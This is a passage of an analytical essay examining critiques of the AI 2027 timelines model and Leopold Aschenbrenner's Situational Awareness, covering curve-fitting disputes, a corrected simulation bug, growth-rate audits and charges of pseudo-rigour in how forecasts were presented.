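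Titotal thought the "benchmarks and gaps" method, which the team preferred, was in many ways worse than the simpler one. He objected that it included a fitted curve the code never used, and that it skips to the date when AI saturates RE-Bench and guesses the horizon and doubling time at that point. The assumed doubling time, about three months, is a third shorter than the current one, even in runs that are supposed to be exponential. He wrote that with Lifland's central values, AI progress seems to freeze for two years and then carry on as before. Without the speed-ups from AI's help, Lifland's median under this method was four years later.

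AI Futures Project replied that this method compares AI with top experts, who work faster than METR's testers, so the plotted curves should be perhaps five times higher. That would improve the superexponential fit for recent models, though the exponential fit would still be poor. The team agreed, however, that the RE-Bench step had little point, blamed the rush to publish, and dropped the step from its next model.

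### Six curves through the same points

METR had only 11 data points when titotal wrote his critique, and the full time-horizon method has about nine adjustable parameters. To show how weakly 11 points constrain a forecast, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One used the forecast's superexponential formula, and the other used a gentler formula of his own, "quadexp". The two fitted about equally well, and both fitted better than the curves in AI 2027. But the superexponential curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the quadexp curve had reached a horizon of only a few months.

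He then drew six possible futures and read off when each would meet the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | What it assumes | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling 20% shorter; the earliest models don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's central values, with AI speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The 2024–25 pace continues as an exponential | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
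| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's trend | The long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not think them equally likely. Each misses some data points, and that needs justifying. The "new normal" curve, for example, leaves out everything before the recent speed-up. He chose the last curve's 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily, to make the point that nobody can tell from the early part of an S-shaped curve where it will flatten.

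The exercise is good evidence against reading a precise date off the data, but weaker evidence against expecting superhuman coders soon, because five of the six curves reach that level within about ten years. Titotal acknowledged this, but said the five curves share assumptions he did not fully accept: that current trends continue, that superhuman coding is achievable in the near future, and that METR's horizons are a reasonable measure of progress towards it. If a system could reach a very long horizon on METR's tasks and still be a poor researcher, all six curves would be irrelevant.

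AI Futures Project said it agreed with this part of the critique, which would have been "very at home on our own blog". It also partly accepted that the model's intervals, though wide, were still too narrow. The two sides still disagreed about what to do next. Titotal wanted a simpler model, arguing that adding parameters without adding data can hide the modeler's preconceptions. The team replied that it would have to account for influences such as AI's help with research anyway, and that including them in the model lets readers see how it does so.

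### The corrected date

In a short first reply in June 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that titotal's points were not strong enough to move their overall median much, but Lifland later added a note saying that they might be. In the longer reply, the median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method with Lifland's estimates moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

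That is a delay of 27 months. Fixing the speed-up bug accounts for about nine of them, the only part AI Futures Project attributes directly to mistakes titotal found. The rest comes from Johnson's findings and other improvements the two critics suggested, with a small effect from the team's own changes.

Correcting the model removed its apparent support for 2027 as a central estimate, since the median now fell almost two years after the end of that year. The corrected model still gave 2027 a 30% chance, which is consistent with the team's position, since they had claimed only that 2027 was plausible. But the 30% still depends on a 45% weight on superexponential growth. Readers who accept titotal's objections to that curve, as well as the bug he found, have reason to put the chance lower, while those persuaded by the team's newer arguments have some reason to put it higher.

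The new median is also close to 2030, Lifland's own estimate when the supplement came out, so the errors affected the published argument for an early date more than they affected his judgement.

AI Futures Project called corrections like this normal in a young field. It cited Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which had inspired many of the project's own choices. Correcting an error in some of that model's key estimates moved its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Such mistakes can make a forecast too late as well as too early, and anyone using these models should expect the next correction to shift the forecast by years.

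## What did critics find wrong with the numbers in Situational Awareness?

Critics of *Situational Awareness* had no simulation to run backwards and no code to search for bugs. They had an argument in prose, which reaches an automated AI researcher by 2027 in five steps:

- Effective compute has grown steadily for years.
- It will keep growing at about the same pace until the end of 2027.
- Each jump in effective compute buys a similar jump in ability.
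- GPT-4 had roughly the ability of a smart high-school student.
- Another jump of the same size therefore produces an AI that can do an AI researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner had decent measurements of past growth but none that linked it to AI's ability to do a researcher's job. Most of the criticism concerned how he inferred one from the other.

### The unit and the trend

One critic, who saw no evidence that AGI was near, called the OOM (order of magnitude) a made-up unit. After other readers replied that orders of magnitude are ordinary mathematics, the critic explained that Aschenbrenner often wrote about OOMs without making clear whether computing power, effective compute or ability had grown tenfold. A defender went through the components of Aschenbrenner's estimate, saying that engineers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run and the operations that better algorithms save.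 The defender conceded that unhobbling, which frees abilities a model already has, is much harder to measure.

This defence holds for the headline sum, because Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of it. It is weaker for his broader account, which relies on unhobbling to turn a chatbot into a colleague. One of his charts also shows unhobbling alongside the two measurable ingredients. The caption calls the chart a rough illustration, but a reader could easily take all three for measurements.

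The trend in algorithmic efficiency is less certain than the trend in computing power. A largely sympathetic reviewer suspected that part of it was a burst between 2019 and 2022, when researchers realised how valuable such gains were, and that returns might already be diminishing. Aschenbrenner also expected the easy gains to run out, but he thought growing spending on researchers would make up for that. Another reader pointed out that efficiency can only be measured against a chosen test. If a new method recognises images equally well with a tenth of the computing power, that is progress in image recognition but tells researchers very little about the distance to AGI.

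### Would the growth last until 2027?

In June 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that Aschenbrenner's arguments were "entertaining and thought provoking, but fundamentally an exercise in trendline extrapolation". They added this to a critique of scaling that they had mostly drafted before the essays came out.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that you can't tell from a trend line when it is about to flatten. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that faster clocks cost too much and brought little benefit. Aeroplane speeds levelled off in the 1970s, mainly because fuel efficiency mattered more to buyers than speed. Both were business decisions, which are hard to predict from a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

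They worried most about training data. Meta's Llama 3 model had already used 15 trillion tokens, and they estimated that transcribing all 150 billion minutes of video on YouTube would yield fewer. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged this problem, but he expected the companies to solve it because researchers had overcome every supposed barrier in the previous decade.

Trent Kannegieter (2024), in the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, called this one of four "leaps of faith" in the essays. He objected that Aschenbrenner offered insiders' optimism instead of a solution. Companies might train on computer-generated data, but Kannegieter asked how they would know it resembled the real world without real data for comparison. Aschenbrenner had also pointed to AlphaGo, which became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. Go ends in a clear win or loss, but Kannegieter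 noted that most tasks for a language model have no such score.

For a while, events seemed to support the critics. In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that most of the industry had still expected scaling to continue a month earlier, before three successive news reports described companies' trouble with their next generation of models. In Fortune (2025), Gary Marcus compared scaling laws to Moore's law, which held for decades and then arguably slowed.

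But companies had already found another way to improve their models. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a few months after *Situational Awareness* appeared. Developers also used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for correct answers. Reinforcement learning raised one DeepSeek model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0% with no extra pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with predicting a category of model that did not yet exist.

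Narayanan and Kapoor claimed only that scaling alone had virtually no chance of leading to AGI. Aschenbrenner did not rely on scaling alone, so the two positions are compatible. Still, his forecast depended on researchers inventing something on time, which makes it riskier than his phrase "straight lines on a graph" suggests.

### What does more computing power buy?

Even if the trend continued perfectly, it would only produce more effective compute. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that researchers had misread scaling laws, which describe how quickly a model's perplexity falls as the model grows. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, which matters little to users. They care about abilities such as writing a working program, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no law that predicts which abilities will appear at the next order of magnitude.

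Aschenbrenner had already answered this objection in a footnote. He called it a misconception that scaling only holds for perplexity, and said researchers can usually find a steady trend in benchmark scores too if they choose the right graph. He cited GPT-4, for which OpenAI had shown consistent improvement on coding problems across six orders of magnitude of computing power. OpenAI had plotted the average logarithm of the pass rate, and on that scale what looks like a sudden jump in the pass rate can become a smooth line.

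In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that abilities become predictable once someone finds a measure that changes smoothly, but said that finding one is hard, especially for tasks that combine several skills. AI research is such a task. OpenAI's graph is good evidence that coding scores rise predictably, but it doesn't show at what score a model could run a research project.

Past underestimates of AI progress gave Aschenbrenner better support. When researchers released MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. Professional forecasters predicted modest progress by June 2022, and the median machine-learning researcher expected even less, but the actual score was 50%. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later.

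Kannegieter thought this record was selective, since models still invented facts and failed at problems unlike those in their training data. He preferred a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating work like their own by 2060, though he mentioned concerns that people who expect fast progress were more likely to answer it. The MATH forecasts are a reason to distrust such surveys, because they show that experts underestimated how fast test scores would rise. But Aschenbrenner's forecast also depended on higher scores translating into work, which the MATH results don't show.

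### Was GPT-4 a smart high-school student?

Aschenbrenner based his rating of GPT-4 mainly on exams, including the SAT and advanced-placement exams, where it beat most high-school students. Kannegieter replied that a competent student can drive a car and serve customers, and won't invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but its accuracy in arithmetic never rose above 10% once the numbers reached five digits. He concluded that putting people and models on one scale hides the differences that limit models.

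His other evidence included the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In July 2024 the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%, which Kannegieter took as a sign that language models cannot reason. Models have since closed that gap. ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, verified a score of 97.5% on the original puzzles.

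Aschenbrenner had conceded that GPT-4 was uneven and worse than a bright student at some tasks. He attributed most of its failures to "hobbling", meaning that the model already had most of the raw intelligence but developers had not yet unlocked it. He may be right, and the success of reasoning models supports his explanation. But the explanation also makes his rating of GPT-4 very hard to disprove, because he could count any failure as a sign of hobbling and any success as a sign of intelligence.

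One sympathetic reviewer found the comparison of GPT-4 to a high-school student reasonable by some measures, but said it might be too generous by about five orders of magnitude for long-term planning. The reviewer didn't specify the unit. If it is effective compute, the gap is as large as the whole increase that Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027, and GPT-4's successors would not reach a high-school student's level of planning until then.

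Aschenbrenner also compared the pace of AI progress to a child developing at three times the normal speed. The reviewer thought normal speed was more accurate. If GPT-4 was like a 17-year-old in 2023, four years at triple speed would produce a 29-year-old, who could well be a researcher, while normal speed would produce a 21-year-old student.

Even so, the reviewer did not expect AGI much later than Aschenbrenner did. The reviewer thought AI research needs some specialised brilliance but not all-round ability, so Aschenbrenner might have overestimated the distance from a bright student to a research assistant. The reviewer called him overconfident but "well over half right". Kannegieter thought the distance was larger, because much of what experts know has never been written down, so no model can learn it from text. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, described an AI researcher's job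 as "fairly straightforward" and said it consisted of reading papers, thinking of ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results.

### How far away is the researcher?

Aschenbrenner said readers who didn't trust the school comparison should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude AGI requires, rather than which year it will arrive. He argued that companies are getting through orders of magnitude quickly this decade by spending far more money and making chips specialised for AI, and that they cannot repeat either gain for long. Progress would therefore be much slower after the early 2030s, so AGI would probably come either soon or a good deal later.

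Suppose a reader knows only that AGI needs between zero and 20 OOMs more than GPT-4, and thinks every value in that range is equally likely. Five OOMs by the end of 2027 would then give a 25% chance of AGI by that date, and four would give 20%. Those odds are high for something so important, and they fit Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", but not his later claim that the world is "on course" for it.

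Aschenbrenner seems to have seen the difference between the median and the mode. In the same passage he accepted that readers could reasonably disagree about the median date and insisted only that the modal year should fall later this decade. Readers of AI 2027 often missed this distinction.

### Checking the growth rates

In June 2025 one reader compared the essays' figures with public data. The reader started from GPT-4's training run of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 and projected growth of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which gave about 3 × 10²⁶ by late June 2025. The reader estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above this trend, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a quarter to half an OOM below it.

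The auditor estimated algorithmic progress by multiplying published savings from better training methods, more efficient model designs and cleaner data. Cautious figures gave a combined saving of about 3.5 times (1.5 × 2 × 1.2), and optimistic ones gave about ten times. The auditor spread these savings over 15 months and got between 0.4 and 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's estimate of 0.5. But 27 months had passed since GPT-4's release, and over that period the same savings come to between 0.24 and 0.44 OOM a year. A commenter also warned that many training methods promise big savings but few developers adopt them for large models.

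The test of unhobbling was even weaker. The auditor attributed a rate of half an OOM a year to Aschenbrenner, who never gave one, and found roughly that rate by converting better test scores into effective compute. This method counts DeepSeek's improvement from 15.6% to 71.0% as a 4.5-fold gain in effective compute. But multiplying a test score by 4.5 is not the same as multiplying computing power by 4.5, and the auditor acknowledged that the conversion was not rigorous.

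The audit concluded that about half an OOM a year each from computing power and algorithms was "roughly supported". With the corrected time span for algorithms, the two together give 0.74 to 0.94 OOM a year. Over the four and three-quarter years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027, slightly longer than the four Aschenbrenner counted, the total would be 3.5 to 4.5 OOMs. This is within his range of three to six but below his best guess of five, and would at most equal the low end of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

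Spending and construction are easier to measure. Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, September 2026). Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending planned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for 2026 at $725 billion (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

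| Measure | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Situation in the June 2025 audit | Latest 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 0.3 GW by mid-2025 (the auditor's interpolation), 1 GW in 2026 | About 0.15 GW | About 0.95 GW |
| AI investment a year | $300 billion in 2025 (interpolation), $500 billion in 2026 | About $320 billion, four companies | About $725 billion, four companies |
| Annual revenue rate from AI, leading company | $10 billion by early 2025, $100 billion by mid-2026 | $13 billion (Microsoft) | More than $65 billion (Anthropic) |

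The cluster was behind schedule in 2025 and has almost caught up, although the auditor counted single training jobs and Epoch AI measured a whole data centre. Investment is well ahead of the forecast, even after excluding spending unrelated to AI. The auditor was too generous in recording the chip forecast as met, because AI chips made up only 6% to 7% of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, less than half the share that Aschenbrenner's trend implied for 2025.

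### Arguments over the grades

In March 2026 another reader asked the AI model Claude to grade the essays' claims against evidence from web searches. The reader supplied the prompts and framing, and Google's Gemini criticised two drafts. Claude called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest-earning company was at $60 billion. A commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially since it was not yet April, and the reader softened the wording. Someone else disputed the figure given for Anthropic.

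Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast combined a growth rate with a $100 billion target that required faster growth. He started from $2 billion in February 2024 and assumed that revenue would double every six months. That gives $64 billion in August 2026, almost exactly where Reuters put Anthropic. OpenAI may now be at a similar level, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). The growth rate he assumed has held up well, but revenue fell about a third short of the target.

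Other commenters thought the scorecard had overlooked the essays' main political claim, an arms race between America and China. One saw no sign of a race, since Chinese companies seemed to be copying American models. Another thought those companies had become much more competitive but saw little sign of a large Chinese push for computing power. The reader added a section on China in response. The builder of a third, continuously updated scorecard picked a different prediction as the clearest miss, Aschenbrenner's expectation that open-source models would fall behind, but wondered whether "wrong" was too harsh. People who agree on the facts can still give different grades, because Aschenbrenner rarely said what would count as a failure.

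In a later assessment, updated in August 2026, Dubach found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions on which the best model then scored 60%, within "the next generation or two", and by May 2026 a Gemini model had scored 94.3%. The industry also came to agree with his warning that electricity would limit the American build-out more than chips would. The political forecasts did much worse. AI companies did not merge into a national project, Congress did not appropriate trillions of dollars, and export controls became looser. Dubach added that readers of specialist newsletters and chipmakers' investor presentations could have worked out most of the technical forecasts themselves. Aschenbrenner's contribution was to commit to dates and to argue that the trends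 would compound.

### What a good grade leaves untested

A scorecard showing that companies are building data centres on schedule supports the first half of the argument. The auditor acknowledged that infrastructure growth does not guarantee proportional growth in ability, and left that question out of the audit. GPQA comes closer to measuring ability, but it is an exam, and critics had objected to treating exam results as evidence of a researcher's skills.

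There is now some evidence on how well AI can do research. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people choosing the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's date. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, independently tested AI agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

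These findings are much closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than readers of Kannegieter's article would have expected. They also suggest that models became good at coding and exams before they developed the judgement that research needs. Critics pointed to this gap in 2024, and neither finding shows that the next OOM will close it.

### Why fewer people checked the workings

*Situational Awareness* drew less technical scrutiny than AI 2027. Titotal found an error in the AI 2027 code that moved the forecast date by months, whereas Aschenbrenner's best-known critics mostly made qualitative arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor said they had not attempted a point-by-point rebuttal. The critic who objected to the OOM was more interested in the essays' narrative and put most of the technical objections in footnotes, without claiming the expertise to press them. The auditor began work because so many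 existing critiques were qualitative.

This is partly because Situational Awareness came without code. A Reddit user could change one number in the AI 2027 simulation and see what happened to the date, but Aschenbrenner's readers had no simulation to run. They could still redo his sum by hand, though, so the missing code cannot be the whole explanation.

A bigger obstacle for critics is that *Situational Awareness* puts no number on the step that matters most. For *AI 2027*, Lifland explicitly estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, so critics could calculate how a different estimate would change the date. Aschenbrenner used school grades, and a critic who thinks GPT-4 was less capable than a high-school student has no formula for turning that judgement into a later year. The *AI 2027* team also paid people for finding errors and replied to critics at length, so it is hard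 to say how much of the difference in scrutiny comes from the code and how much from the bounties.

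## Was AI 2027 presented as more rigorous than it was?

Pseudo-rigour means using technical methods to make a claim look better supported than it is. *AI 2027* published numbers that critics could check, and some were wrong, but errors alone are not pseudo-rigour. The bug in the formula for AI's help with research, for example, was an ordinary error that made the code produce a wrong date, which the team corrected. The charge applies only where the team offered technical work as support for something the work had not produced.

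Titotal also accused the team of presenting AI 2027 as more rigorous than it was. On the website, the team described its supplements as "detailed research supporting these predictions", and he thought a casual reader would mistake all the data and graphs for well-founded extrapolation. His main evidence was a graph that the team had shared widely and a fitted curve in the timelines supplement.

### The graph

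A fold-out box in AI 2027, headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", contained a graph of METR's time horizons with a curve extending them into the future. Scott Alexander reposted a version of the graph on Astral Codex Ten and called it AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo shared a version on Twitter and wrote that a newly tested model was consistent with the team's superexponential prediction, though he thought it was far too early to be sure.

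The timelines model had not produced the curve. Titotal found no trace of it in the code, and Lifland told him it was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the forecast. Titotal also found these problems:

- The caption said each doubling gets 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%.
- The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest models in METR's data.
- It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model, a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15.
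- One version on Astral Codex Ten showed 50% time horizons under an 80% label. The timelines model forecasts only 80% horizons.

The last two were slips. Alexander corrected his label, and later versions of the graph had the right figure for Claude, although the website still had the wrong one when titotal wrote. The missing models are harder to excuse. The team told him it had dropped them because their horizons were too short to mean anything. But GPT-3's horizon was two seconds, and the graph kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was only eight. Putting the two missing models back made the curve fit worse.

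Lifland explained in the online discussion of titotal's article that the team used 15% because its simplified curve ignored AI's help with research, and the steeper rate roughly made up for that. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, a 15% rate reaches Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder in about 28 months, compared with 37 months at 10%. For Jurkovic's lower threshold, the figures are 24 and 29 months. The higher rate therefore shortens the forecast by five to nine months to account for AI's help, which is a reasonable shortcut for a sketch.

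However, Lifland also said the curve had been "set to roughly get SC at the right time" (SC is the superhuman coder). This is a bigger problem than the caption, because the box was supposed to give readers a reason to expect a superhuman coder in early 2027. The team had picked a curve that arrived at about that time, so the graph could not be evidence for the date.

After titotal complained, Lifland compared the curve with real simulation runs, using only those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story. The curve was barely within their range. He had not checked this before publication. He said he had meant to plot a real run but ran out of time, and that this was his mistake.

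Lifland added that models released since then would have been slightly above a correctly drawn curve instead of right on it, which would be a very slight reason to expect superhuman coders sooner than in the story. The error therefore made the forecast look more accurate than it was, but did not exaggerate the case for short timelines. Anyone who saw Kokotajlo's post could have credited the timelines model with a successful prediction that it had not made.

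One commenter asked why the team had not plotted a run from the real model, and worried that the maths made the story more credible while having little to do with the decisions behind it. Kokotajlo agreed that the team should have plotted one, but said "it was annoying and would have taken more time", much the same reason Alexander had given for keeping the story in 2027. Kokotajlo had thought the approximation was good enough because the error bars were so large.

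Another commenter called the graph deceptive. The team's later conduct suggests haste rather than deception, since Lifland volunteered the most damaging facts about the graph. The charge of pseudo-rigour is justified whatever the team intended, because the heading led readers to expect reasons, and the technical graph beneath it showed a date the team had chosen beforehand. Lifland accepted that the team could at least have labelled the graph as separate from the model.

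### The fitted curve that the simulation did not use

The RE-Bench curve is a milder case. The "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, which the supplement estimated by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. The simulation did not use that estimate, because Lifland and Jurkovic entered their own ranges for the date. titotal compared those ranges with the fit.

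| Source of the date | 80% interval for RE-Bench saturation |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve in the supplement | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's input to the simulation | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's input to the simulation | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" these estimates, and their medians make that believable. Titotal put the median wait at about one year for Jurkovic and 1.8 years for Lifland, or roughly spring 2026 and early 2027. Both dates are within the fitted interval or at its edge. But Lifland's interval is about five times as wide as the fitted one, and Jurkovic's most likely date, in the second half of 2025, comes before the fitted interval begins.

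The saturation date affects the result because every later step in the method starts from it. If AI's help with research is left out, shifting that date by a year shifts the forecast date for the superhuman coder by a year.

Titotal first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the supplement, which he said omitted the forecasters' saturation dates. He then found the dates in a table in the RE-Bench section, added a correction and apologised for the word "falsehood". He still thought the supplement implied that the fitted curve fed into the simulation. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that disputes his wider conclusions, accepts his findings about the saturation dates and the public graph.

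The forecasters had good reasons not to rely on the fit, since they couldn't tell from the early scores where the curve would flatten. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0, a third above their estimate for the best humans, and reported that varying it from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that both values are above the saturation score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never saturate RE-Bench. When he let the data choose the ceiling, the fit put AI almost at the ceiling already, which he didn't believe either.

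Lifland defended adjusting a calculation by judgement, and Mowshowitz agreed that forecasters sometimes want to use a calculation as a baseline. They are right about the technique, but the supplement described it badly. It devoted a page to curve-fitting for a method with "benchmarks" in its name, so most readers would have assumed that the fit determined the date. This is a lesser fault than the graph, because readers could have found that it didn't by comparing the table with the fit. Lifland agreed that the supplement should have been clear and promised to fix it.

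### Derived from the research, or informed by it?

One commenter wrote that AI 2027's supplements represented a huge amount of legitimate research, but that its forecasts were "informed by" that research and not directly derived from it. The commenter added that citing the supplements as a reason to believe the forecasts could easily suggest that the research had directly produced them. Lifland granted that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the supplements' length as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He thought the argument mostly held up but that people could misinterpret it.

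Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and was involved in many of the choices about how to present AI 2027, played down the supplements much further. He called the timelines forecast a sanity check of the scenario's basic premise, like a rough estimate a blogger might make to be sure an idea isn't crazy. In his view, people forecasting something this complicated rely on a mental model that takes in far more than any formal model can. He also wondered whether AI 2027 would have been better without the supplements.

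Another commenter replied that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the supplements had not generated the story "in any meaningful sense". Kokotajlo said this went too far. After comparing memories with Lifland, he described what each supplement had contributed. His account matches the order of work Lifland later described to AXRP.

| Supplement | Contribution to the story |
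|---|---|
| Compute | The team put its results directly into the scenario, starting in early 2024 |
| AI goals | Early versions determined which goals the AIs in the story adopt |
| Security | It confirmed that theft of model weights was likely and guided details such as cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | It influenced the choice and spacing of milestones, but was mostly a check |
| Timelines | A crude early version helped Kokotajlo settle on 2027; the published model was mostly a check |

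A part of the story could come directly from a supplement and still be unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose the AIs' goals by listing hypotheses and using the one it thought most probable. He recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Kokotajlo called Habryka's description "somewhat accurate" but thought it undersold the research. Kokotajlo's assessment seems right for the supplements as a group. Habryka's description fits the timelines supplement best and the compute supplement worst. The date was the part of the forecast that most people repeated, and it drew least on the published research.

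A sanity check can still count as support if it could have failed. Kokotajlo said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible, and the modelling was a large part of why his median moved to 2028. But the model had many adjustable inputs. The commenter who had distinguished "derived" from "informed" thought that a forecaster who picks the function and sets the parameters can trivially find a trend to match any belief. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

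The check could have failed, but it was easy to pass. It is decent evidence that informed people could find 2027 plausible, but it does little to support 2027 over 2029 or 2031.

The same commenter thought that extending METR's trend to year-long projects would be better evidence, because METR had measured the trend independently of anybody's intuitions. Habryka disagreed because METR's tasks are well specified and come with tests more or less written, unlike much of AI research. He said that a different set of tasks, such as forecasting or graphic design, would produce drastically different curves. A forecaster needs many assumptions to get from any of these curves to automated research. This is a good argument that every timelines forecast requires judgement, which makes it more important to tell readers where the judgement comes in.

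In its December 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project said it had never asked people to trust the model completely, and that the model's purpose was to give readers "some sense of why we thought 2027 was a plausible arrival year". The model did that, even after corrections. But readers who had seen the phrase "detailed research supporting these predictions" would probably have expected more.

### What readers could have found out

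The team's best defence is that it disclosed a great deal. The code and the forecasters' inputs were public, which let titotal discover that the simulation did not use the RE-Bench fit. The team distinguished the mode from the later medians in the first footnote, and Kokotajlo recalls also explaining the difference to Kevin Roose.

The charge of pseudo-rigour mostly fails on the dates, because the team told readers that it expected AGI later than in the story. But it did so in a footnote that didn't give the size of the difference. When Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that it had moved before publication. He first pointed to the footnote, then remembered that it didn't give his median. The timelines supplement listed medians for Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote it, but not for Kokotajlo,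 the scenario's lead author. Readers had to learn his from a short post or his tweets.

Gary Marcus titled his post *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, as if 2027 were an official date that the team later had to abandon. The team had never claimed to be confident in 2027. It has since objected to articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that implied it was, and to comparisons of its old mode with a newer median. Marcus was better placed than most readers to know this if, as a commenter said while correcting titotal on another point, the team had sent him the full draft with all the research before publication. Marcus is wrong about what the team believed, but he has a point about how it promoted the forecast, since a team that puts a year in its title and shares a graph as its "prediction" can expect people to treat the year as a prediction.

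The review before publication also gave less assurance about the timelines forecast than it seemed to. Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer, was among those who commented on drafts of AI 2027, and Habryka called the process the most intense round of feedback he had seen for any big writing project. But a member of the team later wrote that almost none of those reviewers looked at the timelines write-up, although the team had sent it to the people who received the later drafts. The team did ask a few people, notably the FutureSearch forecasters, to review the timelines forecast. It mainly wanted them to estimate the inputs and did not specifically ask what they thought of the model's structure, and nobody raised the problems that titotal found.

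The same member guessed that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and was surprised that so many of the best criticisms had focused on it. A commenter explained that AI 2027's takeoff speeds were well within the range people had discussed for years, while its timelines were very aggressive and central to its headline claim. The team could fairly say that many people had reviewed the scenario, but treating that as a review of the model was misleading, and the website gave readers no easy way to tell the two apart.

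### The missing disclaimer

Lifland considered adding a clearer warning that the forecasters had chosen many of the inputs by judgement. He hesitated because he feared it would push people outside the rationalist community, the online circle around LessWrong, too far towards thinking the model "useless", when he considered it quite informative. He admitted this without much prompting, and said he had been frustrated that earlier forecasts were not clear about the role of judgement.

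His worry was realistic, because a strong enough disclaimer can make people feel no need to argue with a forecast. Titotal had written his own scenario, *Slopworld*, and said explicitly that it was not a forecast. The AI Futures Project recommended it but noted that titotal didn't stand behind his story as much as the team stood behind AI 2027.

Still, he was wrong to leave the warning out. It is reasonable to trust a model less after learning that its inputs are judgements, even if some readers would overreact. Withholding that fact to prevent overreaction means deciding for readers how confident they should be. The commenter who had raised the issue also thought the omission was bad tactics, because it left the forecast open to takedowns like titotal's, which might damage its credibility more than a plain statement at the start.

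Both the supplement and the PDF's foreword disclosed some guesswork, but the supplement had no note at the top explaining which numbers came from data, which came from judgement, and how much the story depended on either. Even Habryka, who defended AI 2027 throughout, thought the supplements should ideally have opened by saying that they were a check on the authors' views rather than the source of them.

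The group's later labelling makes it clearer whether a date is the forecasters' overall judgement or a model's output. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a table of its past and present forecasts, with separate rows for the team's "all-things-considered" forecasts and for each model's results. The original supplement had also separated the two, but as titotal noted, it included almost no explanation of how the forecasters had reached their overall judgement. The 2027 graph would not have fit in such a table, because it showed neither an overall judgement nor a model's output.

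### The quarrel over the word "bad"

Much of the argument about titotal's critique concerned its title, which called the timeline models "bad". Mowshowitz thought the word served only to lower the status of AI 2027 among people who would never read further. One AI safety researcher defended the title, saying that many people read nothing else and that titotal wanted to tell them the models didn't deserve their prestige. Mowshowitz replied that the title was a good way to do that, but that he would have hoped for a different goal.

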